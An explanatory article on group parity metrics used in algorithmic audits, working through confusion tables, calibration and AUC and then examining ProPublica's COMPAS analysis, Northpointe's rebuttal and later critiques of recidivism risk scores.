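# Group parity metrics as diagnostic tools in algorithmic audits: COMPAS, the healthcare risk algorithm and facial recognition

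## What auditors compare between groups

A group parity metric is a measure of a system's behaviour that an auditor computes separately for two or more groups of people and then compares. Equal values count as parity. The groups are usually defined by a trait that has historically been a basis for discrimination, such as race or sex. The systems usually sort people: they label defendants as high or low risk of committing another crime, select patients for extra care, or decide whether a face matches a photograph on file. Auditors can make the comparison with fairly little knowledge of how a system works inside, which is one reason audits so often begin with it.

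Three investigations made the method widely known. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, tested COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to predict reoffending, for accuracy and bias in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), compared how sick Black and white patients were when a commercial healthcare algorithm gave them the same score. Starting with the Gender Shades study in 2018, academics and later government testers measured how often face software makes mistakes for people of different sexes and skin tones. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, in *Access Denied* (2025), cite all three as cases where auditors used parity metrics to start an inquiry.

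### Audits and access

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. A team inside the company counts as independent if it is separate enough from the engineers who built the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts less weight on accountability and describes audits as structured evaluations that check models and methods against specific criteria. Both definitions cover journalists as well as regulators with legal powers. In practice, journalists and regulators differ mostly in what information they can access.

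An auditor who has only a system's outputs, such as a list of flagged and unflagged people with each person's group, can calculate how often the system flags each group but little else. Zaccour and colleagues report that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had to rely on this comparison in one audit because privacy objections prevented it from obtaining the true outcomes.

An auditor who also knows what later happened to the people can count mistakes, and needs only totals to do so. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the Dutch tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud using only counts of right and wrong decisions by gender. It could not query the model or see the input data, but its figures still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. ProPublica obtained individual records with scores through a public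 records request, so it could regroup and recheck them in ways that totals do not allow.

Auditors need more access to explain a system's mistakes than to measure them. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital and knew what went into the algorithm and what its developers had trained it to predict, so they could look for the source of a gap as well as measure its size. Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed a system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine its internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding code, documentation, training data and deployment details, which let an auditor trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying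 reasoning stays biased.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Limited access is enough to find a gap between groups but rarely enough to explain it.

These comparisons require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Often nobody has recorded this, and Zaccour and colleagues note that guessing it from other data gives unreliable estimates of disparity.

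### One table, five measures

A hypothetical system assesses two groups of 100 people each and flags some as likely to be rearrested within two years. Police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A, rearrested | Group A, not rearrested | Group B, rearrested | Group B, not rearrested |
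|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 40 | 8 | 76 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, or confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the system flagged someone. In group A, the 30 people whom the system flagged and police later rearrested are true positives, and the 10 it flagged whom police did not rearrest are false positives. The 20 rearrested people it did not flag are false negatives, and the remaining 40 people are true negatives. The usual measures are all fractions calculated from these counts, and they differ mainly in which people the denominator includes.

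| Measure | Denominator | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share flagged | Everyone | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged | People without the outcome | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| False negative rate: share missed | People with the outcome | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of flags that proved right | Flagged people | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
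| Overall accuracy: share classified correctly | Everyone | 70 of 100 (70%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |

For the same 200 people, an auditor who looked only at predictive value would report parity between the groups, while one who looked only at false positive rates would report that the system wrongly flags people in group A four times as often as people in group B. Both reports would be correct, and the difference in base rates explains much of the gap between them.

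Error rates with different denominators are easy to confuse. The four people wrongly flagged in Group B are 5% of the 80 members who were not arrested and 25% of the 16 members the system flagged. A newspaper could report either figure as the rate of false alarms. The 5% figure is more useful to someone who will not reoffend and wants to know their chance of being flagged, while the 25% figure is more useful to a judge assessing a flagged defendant.

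Overall accuracy combines false positives and false negatives and depends heavily on the base rate. A system that flagged nobody in group B would be correct about 80 people out of 100 but would miss everyone whom police later rearrested. The 88% in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks, and group B's false negative rate is no better than group A's.

Selection rate is the only one of the five measures that ignores the outcome. Equal selection rates are called statistical parity or demographic parity, and researchers disagree about whether the measure belongs in criminal justice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside. Zaccour and colleagues chose it for their simulated audit of a reoffending model because auditors may distrust rearrest records, given the history of racial bias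 in policing. The choice depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Using any of the other four measures means treating those records as true, so any error or bias in them carries over into the result.

Which type of error harms people depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag can keep someone in jail, false positives are the people harmed, but if it brings extra nursing care, the harm is to false negatives, who needed care and did not get it. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* similarly argues that the disparity that matters most in bail decisions is in the detention of people who would not have reoffended, so comparing every type of error rate is not always meaningful.

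### Scores and thresholds

Most of these systems give a score. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and face recognition software gives a number for how similar two faces are. A person or an institution then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system flags a defendant or treats two faces as a possible match. Every count in the confusion table depends on that choice, because raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. *COMPAS Analysis II*, a chapter of an online course book, shows this trade-off for every possible COMPAS threshold. Among white defendants, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 lowers the false positive rate from about 23% to 5%, but it also lowers the share of reoffenders that the score catches from 51% to 20%. A gap between groups is therefore specific to the threshold at which it was measured, and may be larger or smaller at another.

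Auditors can also examine the score without fixing a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. In notation close to Chouldechova's, where S is the score, R the group, and Y equals 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise, calibration requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = B) for every score s.

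If 60 of every 100 people with a score of 7 reoffend in group A, the same should be true in group B. If only 45 of every 100 did in group B, a 7 would overstate that group's risk. The outcome can also be a quantity, such as a patient's medical costs or number of chronic illnesses, and the auditor then compares the groups' averages at each score.

Calibration resembles equal predictive value, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people who score 8 and 80% of people who score 9 reoffend, and that the system flags exactly these two scores. If three quarters of the flagged people in group A have a 9 and only one quarter in group B do, the predictive values are 75% for group A and 65% for group B. They differ only because the flagged people in the two groups have a different mix of scores.

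Calibration also guarantees less than it seems to. *Relative notions of fairness* calls it a sanity check, because a model that assigns everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between people. A model can also be perfectly calibrated while predicting very well for one group and assigning everyone in the other group that group's average.

The AUC (area under the curve) detects what calibration misses here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. If three people who reoffend score 8, 6 and 3, and two who don't reoffend score 4 and 1, the reoffender scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

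Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be equal in two groups with very different error rates. Adding two points to all five scores above changes neither their order nor the AUC. But if the system flags everyone who scores above 5, it now flags one of the two harmless people instead of neither, which raises the false positive rate from zero to a half.

### Diagnostic, verdict and constraint

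People put parity metrics to three quite different uses, and a good deal of the argument about them comes from running the uses together.

When auditors use a parity metric as a diagnostic, they treat a gap between groups as a reason to look for a cause. Zaccour and colleagues describe this as the common practice among researchers and regard computing the metrics as only the first and least invasive step of an assessment. They link the practice to "harms discovery", a stage of audit work. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, a study based on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a survey of 390 tools, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) found plenty of tools for evaluating systems and argued for better support at other stages, including harms discovery. A metric used this way can be crude, since a false alarm leads only to some further investigation.

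A parity metric has to support a much stronger claim when it is used as a verdict, with a gap taken as proof that a system is biased or parity as proof that it is fair. ProPublica concluded from unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and the score's maker used a different metric to reach the opposite conclusion. Verdicts of fairness can become a formality. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, cites research on how such an audit can satisfy the city's law and still assess bias incompletely.

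A more basic objection to treating parity as proof of fairness is that a bank can keep parity while discouraging one group from applying. If a random half of that group's would-be applicants stay away, the selection rate, error rates and calibration among those who still apply do not change. Hardly anyone would call that bank fair. *Relative notions of fairness* uses this case to argue that statistical criteria alone cannot certify a system as fair, though it also rejects the view that they carry no moral weight.

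The remaining use of a parity metric is as a constraint, where the developer or operator adjusts the system until the metric is equal across groups. In the invented example, one way to equalise the false positive rates would be to lower group B's threshold until the system wrongly flags 16 of its 80 harmless people, up from 4. This would close the gap by wrongly flagging twelve more people in group B, without making anyone in group A better off. Raising group A's threshold instead would spare some harmless people but miss more of those who reoffend. Either way, people with the same score would be treated differently depending on their group, and *Relative notions of fairness* holds that no single answer settles when that is justified. The paper also notes that unequal error rates do not by themselves suggest any particular remedy, which is a good reason to finish the diagnosis before imposing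 a constraint.

The three cases differ in almost every way that matters for such a diagnosis. The face software has two rows in the table below because labelling a face as male or female and matching it to an identity are separate tasks with different kinds of error.

| System | Who audited it | Data they had | Outcome they used | Metric that showed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending score | Journalists at ProPublica | Scores and later criminal records of individual defendants in Broward County, Florida | A new offence on record within two years | False positive and false negative rates |
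| Healthcare risk score | Obermeyer and colleagues, with a hospital | Scores, inputs, training target and patients' health records | Medical costs, and separately illness | Calibration |
| Face analysis software | Academic researchers, in Gender Shades | Outputs for photographs with known labels | The labelled sex of the person pictured | Error rate by sex and skin type |
| Face recognition software | The US standards agency NIST, and testers of British police systems | Outputs for photographs of people with known identities | Whether two images show the same person | Rate of false matches |

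## Unequal false positives in COMPAS: the ProPublica analysis

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, the company behind it, was founded in 1989 by Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan. Brennan wanted a tool that covered the main theories of what causes crime, so COMPAS rates people on nearly two dozen "criminogenic needs", such as substance abuse and social isolation, as well as on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias*, the news story ProPublica published with its statistical analysis, describes a questionnaire of 137 items, completed partly from the defendant's answers and partly from criminal records. The items don't include race, but they cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. Brennan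 told ProPublica that dropping items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

Northpointe kept the exact formula secret, and the number of inputs is disputed. The company, by then trading as equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that there were six, and that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure needs and do not affect the risk score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) interpreted the company's documentation to mean that the software adds up a person's current age, age at first arrest and a few subscales, each multiplied by a weight, and that each subscale combines several questionnaire items. The two accounts may differ partly because a subscale can count as one input or as many. The software converts the raw total to a score from 1 to 10 by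 comparing it with a local population, so a 7 ranks a person relative to others and is not a probability.

### How Broward County used the scores

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded and under a court-appointed monitor. Instead of building another jail, the sheriff's office decided to use the scores to identify people it could safely release. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after arrest, except people facing murder and other capital charges, who could not get pretrial release. The scores went to the judges who decided whom to release before trial. Unlike some courts in Wisconsin, the county did not use them in sentencing.

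It is less clear how much the scores influenced those judges. John Hurley, who oversaw most of the county's release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. ProPublica found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but noted that they may also have been poorer and less able to post bond.

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned that risk scores might be adding bias to the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica did its own study. It chose Broward County, Florida, because the county was large and used COMPAS before trial, and the state had strong open-records laws. Northpointe's 2009 validation study had found that COMPAS was 67% accurate for Black men and 69% accurate for white men, and in 2010 researchers at Florida State University judged its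 accuracy in Broward "equivalent" across races. Neither team checked whether the score wrongly labelled one group as high risk more often than the other.

### From public records to outcomes

The Broward County Sheriff's Office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS before trial, so ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

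The scores did not include outcomes, so to learn who had reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to April 1, 2016. They matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as the Florida State researchers had done. Typing errors in names and birth dates caused some wrong matches, which can hide a real arrest or attach someone else's arrest to a defendant. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. It used the sheriff's racial classifications but published only an overall error rate, which doesn't show whether wrong matches were equally common among Black and white defendants.

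ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if they faced a new charge that led to a jail booking within two years. This followed Northpointe's user guide, which describes the score as predicting a new misdemeanour or felony in that period. ProPublica excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. This measures rearrest, which is only a proxy for offending.

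To calculate the error rates, ProPublica limited its sample to people with two years of follow-up, though it misapplied this cutoff to some of those who reoffended. The sample had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

### The error rates

Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". ProPublica counted both Medium and High as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which gives these counts:

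| | Black, rearrested | Black, not rearrested | White, rearrested | White, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Medium or High) | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged (Low) | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

The rates follow by division:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
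| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a Medium or High score. If the white rate of 23.5% had applied to the 1,795 Black defendants in this group, about 420 would have been falsely flagged instead of 805. White defendants benefited more from the opposite error, since almost half of those who were rearrested had been rated Low. But the predictive values for the two groups are close, and Northpointe based its rebuttal largely on that kind of comparison.

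ProPublica reported that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. This figure is a predictive value, so it covers only the people whom the score flagged. Of those 3,317 people of all races, 2,035 had a new arrest. Counting correct Low ratings as well, the score was right for about 65% of the 7,214 defendants.

ProPublica borrowed its method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army Correctional Services Program. Whiteacre examined another commercial score, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, among 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that it wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white and 25% of Hispanic residents. He urged correctional facilities to check their own scores with a simple table of predictions against outcomes. Any county with its own scores and arrest records could have run the same analysis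 as ProPublica.

### Where to draw the line

No rule in Broward required detention at a score of 5, so ProPublica chose where to draw the line between flagged and unflagged defendants. It grouped medium and high scores together, citing a passage in Northpointe's guide that said supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. Northpointe objected that this grouping inflated the false positive rate. In a technical response, ProPublica answered that the disparity was "starker" when it counted only high scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants were flagged at that threshold.

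The gap between the two false positive rates widened as a ratio, from about two to about three, but narrowed as a difference, from 21 percentage points to 11. Both rates fell because the stricter threshold flags far fewer people. Responsibly's *Demo*, a rerun of the analysis with a software toolkit for fairness checks, gives the number of people at each score in a slightly smaller sample. By those counts, moving the threshold from 5 to 8 cuts the flagged share from 58% to 27% of Black defendants and from 33% to 11% of white defendants. Northpointe was right that the choice of threshold had raised the false positive rates, but that choice had not created the disparity, which remained substantial at the stricter one.

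COMPAS also produces a separate score for violent crime, and ProPublica found a similar pattern there. The false positive rate was 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants, while the false negative rates were 38.4% and 62.6%. The violence score was a poor predictor for both groups, since only about a fifth of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

### "45 percent more likely"

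Black and white defendants in Broward differed in age and criminal record. To allow for this, ProPublica ran a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each characteristic shifts the odds of a result when the others stay the same. Here the result was a score of Medium or High instead of Low. The characteristics were race, sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The model covered the 6,172 people for whom ProPublica had details of the original charge.

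The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Coefficients in such a model are logarithms of odds ratios, and e^0.477 is about 1.61, so a Black defendant's odds of a higher score were 61% greater than those of a white defendant who was otherwise the same in the model. Odds are not probabilities, however. The 45% figure comes from the probabilities for one reference person, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. The model's constant is −1.526, which gives:

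- if he is white, 1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 17.9%
- if he is Black, 1 / (1 + e^(1.526 − 0.477)) = 25.9%

The second probability is 1.45 times the first, but the same coefficient gives a different ratio for other people. A man under 25 with five prior offences has a 76% chance of a higher score if he is white and an 83% chance if he is Black, so the Black defendant is only about 10% more likely to get one. The phrase "45 percent more likely" is therefore much more accurate for a defendant with a clean record than for one with a long record.

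The characteristics in the regression account for a good part of the gap between Black and white defendants' scores, and something they do not capture accounts for the rest. In the same 6,172-person sample, before adjusting for age or record, Responsibly's error rates imply that the odds of a higher score were about 2.6 times as great for Black as for white defendants among people with no new arrest, and about 2.5 times as great among those with one. The regression reduces this ratio to 1.6. These results support a weaker claim than the one in *Machine Bias*, which denied that prior crimes or the type of crime could explain the disparity.

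### Was the regression misspecified?

Northpointe called the regression misspecified, meaning that the form of the model did not suit the data, and disputed how ProPublica had calculated and interpreted the ratios. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was associated with a higher score after adjusting for other differences, not trying to predict who would reoffend. A model with the score as its outcome is a reasonable way to test this, but the reliability of the result depends on how well the model adjusts for those differences.

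Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica's regression did not adjust properly for age. They plotted defendants' raw COMPAS scores against their ages and looked at the lowest scores at each age. These mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, so little besides age should have affected them. If each extra year lowered the score by a fixed amount, as the company's documentation implied, the lower edge of the plot would be a straight line. Instead it was steep for young people and flattened out later. They estimated that ageing from 18 to 24 lowers the violence score about as much as the next 14 or 15 years do. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average than white defendants, so a regression that adjusts poorly for age can attribute an effect of age to race.

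Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's model as assuming a linear effect of age, which does not quite match the published regression. The regression groups people into under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These bands can roughly capture a nonlinear effect, but they ignore age differences within each band. A weaker form of the criticism therefore holds, because if Black defendants under 25 tended to be younger than white defendants under 25, some of the effect of age would still appear as an effect of race. The criticism also applies to prior offences, since the model assumes that a tenth offence raises the log-odds of a higher score by as much as a first.

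Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimated age effect from the raw scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without race among the predictors. Adding race barely improved the predictions. For the general score, it reduced the typical error of one of their more flexible models from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. This is evidence against a large racial effect, but it is not conclusive, because their models explained the remainder poorly and they had no data on the 12 work and education items or the 10 substance abuse items that feed into the scores. They acknowledged that only the makers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

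Missing inputs limit ProPublica's regression in the same way. COMPAS does not ask about race, so the coefficient of 0.477 cannot be a weight in its formula. It reflects factors that affect the score, are missing from the regression, and are more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with similar records. Unemployment could be one such factor. People who disagree about whether a court may properly consider a defendant's job prospects would interpret the coefficient differently.

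ProPublica also responded to the complaint that it had ignored the groups' different rearrest rates. It calculated a likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged, and got 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how far a flag moves the odds from their starting point. A flag raised the odds of rearrest from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. The flag was more informative about white defendants, but those flagged were still less likely to be rearrested than flagged Black defendants because their starting odds were lower.

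### Who bore the errors, and why

The error table compares scores with later arrests, so it does not depend on any of this modelling. It shows that among Broward defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a Medium or High score. The finding holds for the stricter threshold and the violence score, and the 6,172-person sample gives similar false positive rates of 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants. The finding does not imply that anyone at Northpointe intended the gap.

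The table doesn't show what causes the gap, though, because very different formulas could produce it. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Few people would call such a model racially biased in its design, yet its error rates would be similar. The higher rearrest rate among Black defendants also raises their false positive rate. Questions about work and family background could widen the gap further, as could data errors. Rudin and colleagues found people with long and serious criminal records who had the lowest possible score, which they thought hard to explain unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. An auditor would need the formula's weights and each defendant's answers to separate these causes. Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of the formula and withheld the calculations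 as proprietary.

The unequal errors are also errors in labels, and a wrong label does not necessarily harm the defendant. Some defendants wrongly labeled high risk may have gone home the next day. To find out how many spent longer in jail because of the score, ProPublica would have had to study the judges' decisions in much more detail.

A less famous result in the same analysis shows how a gap between groups can help auditors look for its cause. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated High reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. An obvious possible cause was that Broward was not using the version of the test that Northpointe had designed for women. The county could have tried that version and measured the gap again.

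### COMPAS and similar scores in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS remains in use a decade later. In its reentry report for the 2025 fiscal year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections says it uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess people's needs and their risk of reoffending. The results influence which programmes people enter and how officers supervise them. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists COMPAS, the Public Safety Assessment and Virginia's VPRAI among the tools that American courts use before trial and at sentencing, in a survey of AI in criminal justice that covers 2025.

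The Public Safety Assessment came from a charitable foundation that also funded ProPublica. Volusia County Pretrial Services, elsewhere in Florida, adopted the tool in January 2016, a few months before ProPublica published its findings. The agency still listed the tool in its report for the 2025 fiscal year, when 14,613 people in the county had a first court appearance, where the judge decides on release. In its 2025 annual report, Osceola County, also in Florida, recorded using risk assessment tools for 8,232 defendants.

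Much of the criticism since 2016 has focused on secrecy. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, recommends tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated, and it cites COMPAS as a proprietary tool whose factors and weights the company refuses to share. A 2024 Nebraska law required the state's corrections department to examine the risk tools that its prisons, parole board and probation service use, which led to *Risk Assessment Study* (Welch, 2025). The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) still lists risk assessment among the high-stakes uses where complex algorithms pose the greatest risks to equity.

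Michigan's corrections department planned to start testing a new way of classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons, with technology from a non-profit called Recidiviz. A prisoner's classification affects how freely he can move around, how closely staff watch him and which courses he can take. *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) reported that the system is a rules-based algorithm and that, according to Recidiviz, it does not use AI to classify people. Comparing error rates is still relevant, since COMPAS is also a fairly simple formula by its maker's account. Michigan officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) noted that their public announcement did not explain how they had calculated that figure.

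## Equal accuracy and equal predictive value: the maker's answer

Northpointe answered on July 8, 2016, about six weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared, with a 37-page report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, the company's co-founder. In *Response to ProPublica*, a web page about the report, the company "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its statisticians used ProPublica's data and argued that ProPublica had calculated the wrong fractions. They proposed two other comparisons, accuracy equity and predictive parity, and said COMPAS passed both.

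### Accuracy equity

Accuracy equity means that a score has the same AUC in each group. Northpointe found that the general reoffending score had an AUC of 0.69 among Black defendants and the same among white defendants. So in about 69% of pairs within each group, counting ties as half, a defendant who was arrested again within two years has a higher score than one who was not.

Others in the dispute also found COMPAS about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, September 2016) reported AUCs of 0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants, with no significant difference. ProPublica had already reported concordance of 62.3% for Black and 62.5% for white defendants. Concordance is related to the AUC but also takes account of how soon people reoffend. ProPublica's figures are lower partly because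 it used the three risk bands instead of the ten scores. For all defendants together, switching to the ten scores raised concordance from 63.6% to 66.4%.

Accuracy is equal for the two groups, but modest. ProPublica pointed out that Northpointe's 2009 validation study cited a rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory. An AUC of 0.69 falls just short of that. Flores and colleagues used a more generous scale, on which 0.64 is a medium effect and 0.71 a large one, and called the accuracy moderate to strong.

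Accuracy equity cannot rule out inflated scores for one group, which is roughly what ProPublica alleged, because the AUC compares people only with members of their own group. If every Black defendant's score were raised by the same amount, ignoring the ceiling of 10, that group's AUC would not change.

Average scores in the Broward data show how equal AUCs and unequal errors can occur together. Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated them for 5,278 defendants:

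| | New arrest within two years | No new arrest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 6.24 | 4.22 | 2.02 |
| White defendants | 4.72 | 2.94 | 1.78 |

In each group, defendants who had a new arrest scored about two points higher on average than those who didn't, which is why the AUCs are close. But both averages are more than a point higher for Black defendants, and Black defendants with no new arrest average within half a point of white defendants who had one. A real difference in risk would also shift the averages, so the table doesn't show that anyone inflated the scores, and the AUC can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

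*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) measures what the AUC within each group leaves out by also pairing defendants across groups. Each pair has one defendant who did not reoffend and one who reoffended violently. Within groups the AUCs are again similar, at 0.737 for Black and 0.701 for white defendants. Across groups, the score ranks the reoffender higher 81% of the time when the reoffender is Black and the other defendant is white, but only 60% of the time when the races are reversed, where chance would give 50%. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) reports the same contrast over the whole range of scores, with a small difference within groups and a large one across them.

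Hamilton found Northpointe's use of the AUC inconsistent with its dismissal of false positive and false negative rates as useless to practitioners, because the AUC is calculated entirely from those rates. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the share of non-reoffenders flagged at every possible threshold. In its 2017 guide to COMPAS, Northpointe also cited similar error rates in a California county as evidence of fairness, a year after telling ProPublica that such rates were the wrong measure.

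Northpointe's curves for Black and white defendants were nearly identical. ProPublica replied that the company had smoothed them, that smoothing suits a continuous measurement but not a score with ten possible values, and that the unsmoothed curves differed. The gap in errors does not depend on which side was right, because a shared threshold can put two groups at different points on the same curve.

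### Predictive parity

Northpointe's stronger argument starts from the label a person received and looks at what happened next. With ProPublica's counts, the error shares are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Medium or High), no new arrest | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Rated Low, new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

Northpointe described the differences as slight and took them as evidence of predictive parity, but did not test whether they could be due to chance. Hamilton did, and found both statistically significant. Under both labels, Black defendants were somewhat more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants with the same label. Hamilton counts the gap among people rated Low as a disparate impact on Black defendants, but a label that understates someone's risk would normally help that person. On this measure,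 COMPAS if anything slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants.

Predictive values at a single threshold are a coarse test, though, because they combine everyone who scored from 5 to 10, and the two groups have different mixes of scores within that range. In the counts that Flores and colleagues published, 46% of flagged Black defendants had a High score, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants. If the white group had had the same mix as the Black group, its share with a new arrest would have risen from 59% to 62%, closing about half of the gap with the Black group's 65%. Equal predictive values can also hide differences between groups. If Medium and High scores meant new-arrest rates of 50% and 80% in one group but 60% and 70% in the other, and each group were split evenly between the two bands, both predictive values would be 65%.

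The choice of threshold also matters more than Northpointe's argument suggested. The company objected to counting Medium scores as flags. If only High scores count, 44% of unflagged Black defendants and 35% of unflagged white defendants in the same tables had a new arrest. The gap grows from six points to nine, so COMPAS does worse on one half of Northpointe's own test under the stricter threshold.

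A mistake in ProPublica's data also affects predictive values more than error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had kept people if it could follow them for two years or if they reoffended within two years. Someone scored late in the period therefore entered the sample only by reoffending. As a result, the sample had over 40% too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But with the corrected rearrest rate and the same error rates, about 52% of flagged defendants would have a new arrest instead of 61%. If the surplus was spread evenly, the figures would be about 54% for Black and 50% for white defendants, which is still rough parity but makes the score look much weaker.

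### Did ProPublica mislabel its numbers?

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error as another. It called false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors" and the shares in the predictive-parity table "Target Population Errors". Hamilton found neither term in the company's earlier public documents on COMPAS. The distinction is still real, and the accusation deserves an answer.

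*Machine Bias* described Black defendants as almost twice as likely as white defendants to be "labeled a higher risk but not actually re-offend", a line that Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) later quoted. "Almost twice" is correct only among defendants who did not reoffend, a restriction the sentence leaves out. A table in the story put similar words beside the rates for that group, 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. A reader could easily take the words to be about people with a higher-risk label, but among those people, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Taken literally, the words describe the share of all defendants who got the label and then did not reoffend, which was 805 of 3,696 Black defendants (22%) and 349 of 2,454 white defendants (14%), a ratio of about one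 and a half.

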